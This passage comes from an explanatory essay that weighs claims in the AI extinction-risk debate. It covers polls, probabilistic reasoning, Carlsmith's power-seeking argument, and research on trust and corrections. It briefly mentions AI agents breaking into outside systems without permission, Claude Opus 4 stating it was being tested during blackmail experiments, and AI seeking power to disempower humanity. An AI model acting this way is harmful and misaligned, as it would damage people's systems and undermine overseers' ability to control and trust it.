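The institute's interest still shows in the design of its poll. In it, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentions no drawback. The institute's respondents also came from online panels that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. The 82% is still some evidence of public opinion, but the 65% who preferred required government reviews of powerful models to voluntary ones is a better guide, because those respondents had to choose between two options.

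The claims that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that most want companies to slow down or stop are both *accurate*. Applying either claim to "most people" is *misleading as worded*, because opinion about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

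### Do most people expect AI to destroy humanity?

People may want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs or their children, so none of the questions about speed shows that they fear extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That worry is closer to a fear of extinction, but the harm could be anything from a car accident to the end of the species.

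Campaigners can cite a 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov in which 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. But in June of that year, YouGov found that 43% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Many people probably have no settled view and respond to the wording, since otherwise some of them think AI is likely to destroy humanity but aren't even somewhat concerned about it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

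The claim that most people fear AI will destroy humanity is *misleading as worded*. A majority of Americans called this outcome likely in one poll, but fewer than half said they were concerned about it in another. The two questions are not equivalent, and "likely" has no fixed meaning. Someone who expects nuclear war to destroy humanity first could still think AI is dangerous. Public worry has probably grown since 2023.

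## What happens to an argument when one of its premises fails?

A false premise makes an argument unsound, but the conclusion may still be true. "Whales are fish, and all fish live in water, so whales live in water" has a false premise and a true conclusion. Similarly, a campaigner who says that most people fear AI will destroy humanity is misreporting the polls, but AI could still be dangerous.

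Rejecting a conclusion because someone argued for it badly is a fallacy, which logicians call the argument from fallacy. A sceptic commits it by concluding that AI is safe because the Air Force drone never killed its operator, and someone on the other side commits it by concluding that superintelligence must be close because AI progress hasn't stalled.

### Premises, evidence and illustrations

How much a false claim damages an argument depends on how the speaker used it. If the argument needs the claim as a premise, the argument fails. If the claim was one piece of evidence among several, the conclusion becomes somewhat less probable. If it was only an illustration, the argument is unaffected. For example, the story of King Midas is a myth, but the point it illustrates about badly specified wishes doesn't depend on the story being true.

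The same story can serve any of these purposes. The drone story can illustrate badly designed rewards, but it does not prove that a military AI has already turned on its operator.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give an example of how a conclusion can still be true when some of its premises are mistaken. Pollsters telephone 1,000 people, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 of them are Democrats depends on every answer, so a single mistake can make it false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true with up to 29 mistakes.

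### How doubt adds up

People are seldom certain of their premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how that uncertainty carries over to the conclusion. Call the chance that a statement is false its uncertainty. In a valid argument:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing this result in 1966. The reason is simple. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that can't be more than all the separate chances added together. Suppose an argument has five premises and each is 90% probable:

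5 × 10% = 50%

A valid argument with five premises, each 90% probable, guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 50% probable. The 50% figure is the worst case, in which no two premises ever fail together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The conclusion could still be probable, but other evidence would have to show that.

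Adams and Levine also showed that some premises count for less. Take the claim that AI agents have entered outside computer systems without permission. The Hugging Face break-in is enough to establish it, and so is the Medicare one. If each report has a 10% chance of being wrong, each counts at half weight:

½ × 10% + ½ × 10% = 10%

The claim is at least 90% probable, even if the two reports might be wrong together. A premise gets full weight if the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and no weight if it is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weight the "degree of essentialness", a precise version of a load-bearing premise.

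### Correcting for bad testimony

Expert opinion doesn't logically imply that AI will cause extinction, so we can't use Adams's rule to work out how much to trust that opinion. We need Bayes' rule instead, which multiplies the odds a person starts with by the strength of the new evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

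Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19. She hears that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance, and decides that this doubles the odds to 2 to 19:

2 ÷ (2 + 19) ≈ 9.5%

Then she learns that most of the researchers never replied and that the question included outcomes other than extinction. She decides that the survey should have raised her odds by only a fifth, to 1.2 to 19:

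1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 19) ≈ 5.9%

The correction removes most of the increase, but it gives her no reason to go below the 5% she started with, because weak evidence for a claim isn't evidence against it. Nobody has measured how strong such testimony is, so the doubling and the fifth are only illustrative.

Counting the same evidence repeatedly can distort an estimate more than exaggerating its strength does. If she read five articles about the same survey and mistook them for five independent findings, she would double her odds five times, to 32 to 19, which is a probability of 63%.

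### Which steps do the failed claims support?

The table matches claims from the public debate to the steps of the two arguments. The last column shows what is left for each step after a correction.

| Side | Claim | Step it supports | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | AI already improves itself without people | Companies will soon build AI more capable than people | Faster progress at Anthropic, partly thanks to AI |
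| Alarm | A drone killed its operator in a simulation | Nobody can reliably control what such systems aim at | The break-ins of 2026 |
| Alarm | Humans have exterminated half of all species | Such systems could kill everyone | The many extinctions that humans did cause |
| Alarm | AI is "basically not regulated" | Development won't stop by itself | American developers still need no approval before release |
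| Alarm | Half of AI researchers give extinction a 10% chance | None; it is testimony about the conclusion | A smaller or vaguer version of the same testimony |
| Sceptical | The probabilities are guesses | They have no scientific basis | The whole claim |
| Sceptical | AI progress has hit a wall | Limits keep such systems out of reach | Weaker results on tasks that need judgment |
| Sceptical | Only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk | Most experts worry about other things | Most researchers name another worry first |
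| Sceptical | Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | The same | An untested possibility about laws and funding |

Most of the failed claims on the side of alarm are evidence or illustrations, and every step in the argument has other support. The steps are still uncertain. Two of them are about systems that nobody has built yet, and facts about a drone or a rhinoceros can't settle what those systems will do. If a reader gave each of the four steps an 80% chance, Adams's rule would guarantee only that the conclusion had at least a 20% chance. Speakers who put the chance of extinction above 10% rely much more on expert testimony, so their case suffers more when a survey turns out to be weaker than they thought.

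The sceptical argument, by contrast, uses the claim about distraction as a premise, and has no other premise to replace it if it fails. The advice to deal with present harms instead of extinction risk also assumes that we can't do both. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar gap in what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, which says that AI is dangerous because of familiar human failings and that we should work on those rather than on doomsday scenarios. They accept that many serious AI risks come from such failings, but say that a further argument is needed to show why people shouldn't work on both.

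Correcting a fact may change few minds if the dispute is about something else. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change the views of worried and sceptical forecasters. The best questions tended to be about alignment research for the worried group, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI harmfully seeking power for the sceptics. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered much less to both groups.

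### Carlsmith's six steps

Readers can see more clearly which facts matter when each step of an argument has a probability. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith, who worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power against people's wishes and permanently disempower nearly everyone, an outcome people might survive.

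Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. His *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports how a group of superforecasters judged the same steps in May 2023. The last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's total would have been if he had been certain of the step in that row.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total if certain |
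|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 80% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 7.9% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 12.8% |
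| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.4% |
| All six steps multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | |

Claims about how fast AI is improving bear mainly on whether powerful AI becomes feasible. Complete certainty that it will would have raised Carlsmith's overall estimate only from about 5% to 8%. Greater confidence that safe systems are hard to build, or that humans would lose control permanently, could have raised it the most. Popular statistics provide the least evidence about those two steps.

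The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. They disagreed with him about what happens once unsafe systems are in use, especially whether a trillion-dollar disaster would escalate into the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's own totals ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low or high estimates for every step, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. By May 2022, that estimate was above 10%.

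*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his steps as claims researchers can look for evidence about. One is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are relevant to that claim because Claude Opus 4 sometimes stated that it was being tested.

### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning. Prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won.

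Yudkowsky thinks that when people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having gone well. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked. People also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid extreme probabilities such as 95%, so each extra stage lowers the overall estimate.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applies this to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say something near 50% at each step, and six such steps give 1 in 64, whatever the subject. Soares's own numbers for a three-step version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He also applies the method in reverse, to the chance of survival. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem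 and a competent research culture, then giving these 50%, 75% and 60% leaves humanity a 22.5% chance.

Those survival numbers weren't his real estimates, but they make a useful test. The chances of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%, but 5% and 22.5% add up to only 27.5%, so at least one of the calculations must be badly wrong. Anyone who estimates the chance of disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it should also try estimating the chance of survival that way.

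Carlsmith replied that some events do need many things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is right in those cases. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He agreed, though, that his steps on a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed. He had also said in his report that the result was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps.

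Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance of being frozen and later revived, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate ridiculous. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method more generally. He points out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will go from seeing an offer to buying, and that it works much better than guessing the total. One surprising election doesn't show that the method usually fails, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

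The superforecasters' answers provide some evidence of a bias. When they estimated the whole chain directly, they said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. But part of that gap could come from the arithmetic, because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't necessarily give the same result as multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median.

Dividing up an event can also exaggerate its probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up many routes to disaster overstates the risk if each estimate is slightly too high. If there are 20 routes and each has a 1% chance of happening, the total risk is at most 20%, but estimating each at 3% and adding them gives 60%. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years,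 because 99% sounds safe, and so implies a 63% chance of extinction over the whole period.

So the objection is a good reason to think Carlsmith's 5% may be too low, but not to replace it with 77%, which depends just as much on personal guesses.

### Is 1% enough to act on?

A speaker who loses the evidence for a 10% chance of human extinction from AI may still have a case for a 1% chance. That may be enough to justify some policies but not others.

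Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers put on preventing one death, about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than the country's annual economic output per person. Spread over two decades, it could justify spending about 5% of national output each year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

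Lowering the risk estimate from 10% to 1% therefore reduces the justified safety budget but still leaves a case for having one. But the $100,000 is the value per person of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth $1,000 per person.

Halting AI is different, because it would also mean losing the benefits. Jones has calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, the limit is 33%. If extra income matters less to people who are already well off, the limit falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even that more cautious society should accept about 25%. Whether to stop can therefore depend on whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and on what a person expects AI to cure. *The Economics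 of p(doom)* (2025) also examines how much risk to tolerate, but does not predict the true probability because the uncertainty is so great.

The usual objection is that a calculation of this kind can justify almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. If somebody can choose the probability as freely as the mugger chooses the reward, the multiplication proves nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), and Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy because of the same weakness.

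A 1% risk is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, though, and people buy insurance and governments build flood defences against smaller risks. The objection would fail if we knew that the risk was 1%, but we don't. If the risk were 1 in 20 million, Jones's method would value removing it at 50 cents per person. Advocates can give up the 10% figure, but they still need reasons to think that the risk isn't negligible, and those reasons have to come from the steps of the argument.

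The case for a less burdensome policy depends less on the estimated probability of extinction. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would make sense even if the only danger were more computer break-ins, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need a much stronger justification.

### When sceptical premises expire

Sceptics can lose their evidence in the same way. Suppose a man puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5%, then hears that AI progress has stalled and halves his odds, which brings him to about 2.6%. When he learns that it hasn't stalled, he should return to 5%, or go higher if he had expected a slowdown. Many people correct only the errors that had moved them toward a conclusion they disliked.

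Premises about what AI can't do are especially likely to become outdated. Richards and colleagues warned against focusing on extinction "in the distant future", and a reader now has to check that phrase against more recent forecasts. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were evidence of AI's limits for about eight months. Sceptics who say "AI can't do this" should add a date to the claim, and so should campaigners who say that AI is unregulated.

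Sceptics still have other arguments if the claim about limits fails. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. AI might stop improving for technical reasons, people might ban further research, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The evidence from 2026 makes an early technical limit seem less likely, and the break-ins weaken confidence in oversight, at least as companies practised it then.

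The hope that AI will have harmless goals is harder to judge. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and his co-authors did too little to undermine it. They say that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Svarc replies that a father needs some power and resources to care for his children, but this doesn't make him want unlimited power. Svarc says they would have to show that seeking power is the best plan for a wide range of AI goals even when it destroys humanity. They also cited a list of AI failures as evidence that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, can't produce safe goals. Svarc checked the list and found that half of its examples were older than the method.

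How much a sceptic loses when a premise fails depends on how many others he has. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives five reasons why catastrophe might not happen, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. He puts a 10% chance on nobody ever building superintelligence, 70% on ordinary training making it safe, 70% on better methods doing so, 60% on people shutting it down after a near miss, and 20% on it being unable to defeat us:

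0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog's total of 2.6% would rise only to 2.9% if superintelligence were certain. If instead ordinary training had no chance of making it safe, the total would be 8.6%. Harms thinks that these five stages fall into the trap Yudkowsky described, and that the real risk is much higher. But Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself a "rosy optimist", finds even 2.6% alarming. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident, and he wants the world to do far more to prevent that.

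## Do factual errors cost the people who make them public trust?

Disproving the drone story doesn't weaken the rest of a campaigner's argument, but it may make people less willing to listen to it. That reaction can be reasonable, because few listeners can judge claims about alignment research for themselves. They use the claims they can check to decide how far to trust a speaker on the others.

Nobody seems to have measured how much public trust people lose when they make factual errors about AI. Researchers have tested whether warnings about AI change minds, but apparently none has corrected a false claim about AI risk and then asked people how much they trusted whoever made it. There is also no sign that anyone polled the audience before and after two real corrections, when the Air Force colonel withdrew his drone story and when the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its LEAP report.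 The nearest evidence comes from studies of AI messages and of mistakes in other fields.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports people's answers to the same questions before and after the event. One question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

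| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. The less people already knew about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

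People who spend an evening at a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys and could be matched, there was no comparison group, and one of the two authors was the speaker. The surveys didn't measure how much people trusted Soares, and there was no follow-up weeks later. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views for at least a few minutes. The claim "A Harvard audience puts the risk at 70%" would be *misleading as worded*.

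### What makes people worry

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that described the same problem with statistics. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that didn't come from a news report. An invented story can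 evidently raise concern at least as well as a true one, so a campaigner who measures success by concern alone has little reason to check the facts.

Warning about extinction is a poor way to recruit people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages and pick the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The ranking only compares messages, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked ones have no effect. The researchers also campaign for public action on AI risk.

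How people respond to a warning also depends on who gives it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held by a message-testing firm that summer. In the first round, the firm quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. These convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In the second round, the firm told the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead, and those participants found catastrophic risk more plausible. The groups were small, the firm gave no figures, and it had also changed other parts of the script.

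A larger survey also suggests that people can worry about AI without trusting the executives who warn about it. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

A speaker can also lose credibility without getting anything wrong. Axios reported that many people took Evan Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", but neither complaint is about whether what he wrote was true. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions if they had first read that it was politically biased.

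### Glaciers and stolen emails

The best-known exposed error in a warning comes from climate science. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article about one glaciologist's views. When an Indian government paper questioned how fast the glaciers were melting, the IPCC's chairman called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly substantiated.

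Two months earlier, someone had published more than a thousand emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Several inquiries found no fraud, though one criticised the researchers for a lack of openness.

The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in autumn 2008 to 57% at the turn of 2010. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, who ran those surveys, concluded in 2013 that the emails had contributed to the fall, along with other causes such as the recession. Trust in scientists had fallen mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The later survey ended before the IPCC admitted the glacier mistake, so it can't show how that mistake affected trust.

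In a BBC poll in February 2010, 73% of the Britons who had heard about flaws in climate science said the stories hadn't changed their view of the risk. That June, Jon Krosnick of Stanford found that only 13% of Americans both knew about the IPCC's mistakes and thought they showed that climate scientists shouldn't be trusted. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, so these figures may understate the damage. But interest faded quickly. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that web searches for "climategate", the nickname for the email affair, halved about every six days.

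Like the claim about half of AI researchers, the glacier date spread because each writer trusted the one before. But the IPCC had much other evidence, and anyone can measure a glacier. Much of the case for AI extinction rests on arguments about systems nobody has built, so its advocates have less other evidence to rely on when a figure turns out to be wrong. An exposed error may therefore damage public trust in them more than the climate case suggests.

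### False alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

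JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found more reassuring results. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter, and most people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People may act differently in a real emergency than they say they would in a survey, so the data on deaths are probably better evidence.

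In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. False alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did.

Tornado warnings are issued every year, and by morning everyone knows whether a warning was right. People could never learn that an extinction warning was right, because nobody would be left. If Hubinger's lower limit is exactly correct and the chance of extinction by September 2036 is 10%, there is a 90% chance that his warning will look like a false alarm.

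A definite deadline makes this worse. If people are still alive in 2031, many will remember Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, but fewer will remember that he said "could". David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 published predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates of 48 had passed. They argued that failed predictions like these undermine trust, but they didn't measure the effect.

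### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Many communicators leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them sound unreliable. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it reduces trust in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including readers of the BBC News website. People saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, some with a numerical range and some with a verbal hedge. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly after verbal hedges.

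In a 2022 experiment, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults an announcement about Covid-19 vaccines that sounded either certain or uncertain, then told them that the vaccines might work less well than the announcement had suggested. Those who had read the certain version lost more confidence in the vaccines.

These results favour stating uncertainty, but the ranges were narrow compared with those in the AI debate. An unemployment rate might be a few tenths of a percentage point out, whereas estimates of the chance of AI extinction run from almost zero to more than 99%. Nobody has shown that people still trust a speaker who gives a range that wide. But hiding the range would repeat the overconfidence of the vaccine announcement.

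### What a correction does

Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020 and found that they improved accuracy, in most cases for at least two weeks. Evidence can weaken even people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling or specific enough. After a chatbot responded to the particular reasons believers gave, their confidence in their theory fell by about a fifth, and it was still down two months later.

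Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found that a correction doesn't quite remove the effect of the original claim. Corrections worked better if they came from the source of the error, and worse if they came late or people had heard the error repeatedly. People have repeated the claim about half of AI researchers for years, so correcting it now is harder.

People who stop believing a claim may still trust the person who spread it. During the 2016 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues later varied how many of a politician's statements were false. Corrections didn't change how people felt about the politician when false and true statements were equally common, and made their feelings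 only very slightly less favorable when false statements clearly outnumbered true ones.

Politicians have loyal supporters, so they may lose less trust over an error than a researcher would. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek found that the public cared more about how a scientist responded when a finding failed a repeat test than about whether the finding had been right. Jessica Freitag and colleagues found that when a news outlet published a correction, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell, probably in part because many readers learn of a mistake only when it is corrected. A campaigner who honestly corrects a mistake therefore can't count on being admired for it, and may lose trust.

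In all these experiments, the researchers showed the correction to everyone who had seen the error. Outside experiments, most people who see an error never see the correction, which is why the old LEAP figure still circulates.

### The dispute over simple figures

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that to win public support, scientists have to offer "simplified, dramatic statements", and that each must find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have quoted these remarks for decades, often leaving out the last sentence.

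Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, also favours simplicity. He told The New York Times, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, that listing dozens of policies "dilutes the message". AI safety groups have since started recruiting online video makers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a short video has little room for caveats.

Short statements can still be accurate. The 2023 statement is 22 words long and contains no probability, survey result or date that could turn out to be wrong. The claim that the public will listen only to a simple, dramatic figure is *unsupported* by the research on AI messages. Ward's participants responded more to a person than to statistics. In *UK Compass*, a British test of five policy messages, the strongest ones stated who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done.

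Others fear that one exposed error will discredit everything else a speaker says, and some critics do use errors this way. Techdirt attacked the survey claim in *The AI Dilemma* as "Dubious Survey Stats", as part of a case that the whole talk was "Panic-as-a-Business". But Weiss-Blatt, who wrote that article, also has objections that better fact-checking wouldn't remove. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic".

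Members of the public who reject the warning often have reasons unrelated to errors. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. The claim that a single exposed error destroys a speaker's credibility with the public is unsupported, and the research on politicians and climate scientists counts against it. Speakers are more likely to lose the trust of people who were already suspicious, or to lose trust after a long run of errors. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on trust in science, argues that "repeated, unfulfilled promises" gradually wear trust down.

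None of these studies looked at legislators, their advisers or journalists. A minister's adviser who finds one wrong figure in a briefing may well disregard the rest, and a campaign may depend on a few dozen such readers. This is the strongest argument for insisting on accuracy, though nobody has tested it.

### When sceptics are wrong

Sceptics take a similar risk when they reassure people. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed Americans in tornado country and found that people trusted forecasters less if they thought forecasters often missed tornadoes or raised too many false alarms. In L'Aquila, Italy, for example, a civil protection official told residents in March 2009 that a series of small earthquakes posed no danger. Six days later a large one killed more than 300 people. A court convicted the official of manslaughter, and appeal courts upheld his conviction but cleared six scientists.

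A sceptic can lose credibility by being wrong about what AI can do, but not by being wrong that AI will never kill everyone, because nobody would survive to see the error. Newport states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". If either company does so and people survive, everyone will know that he was wrong. He would risk less credibility by saying how confident he is and what result would change his mind.

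Sceptics' claims about public opinion can go out of date too. Earlier in 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that, according to a British group's tests, the extinction message had "largely failed". In September, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. Both results can be true, because a person can be concerned about extinction and still care more about jobs, but anyone who quotes Ng now should include the later poll. No study shows whether Ng, Newport or those who said AI progress had hit a wall lost any trust.

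### Citing figures

The research supports a few habits for both sides:

- Give a numerical range, and say which event and period it covers. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a range costs little trust, and less than a vague verbal hedge.
- Sound only as certain as the evidence allows. In Batteux's experiment, the confident announcement did more damage once the facts changed.
- For a vivid example, choose something that happened. In Engagious' focus groups, a script about the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophic risk more believable than an earlier script that quoted the executives' warnings.
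- Leave out doubtful claims, even as illustrations. Swire-Thompson's participants forgave some false statements but cooled slightly when most were false.
- Correct your own mistakes quickly, and give the right figure. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work best from the source of the error and worse after a delay, though Freitag's results suggest that this may cost some trust.
- Date any claim about AI's limits, and add nearer, checkable predictions to any warning of extinction. Ripberger's survey suggests that people judge forecasters by both their false alarms and their misses.
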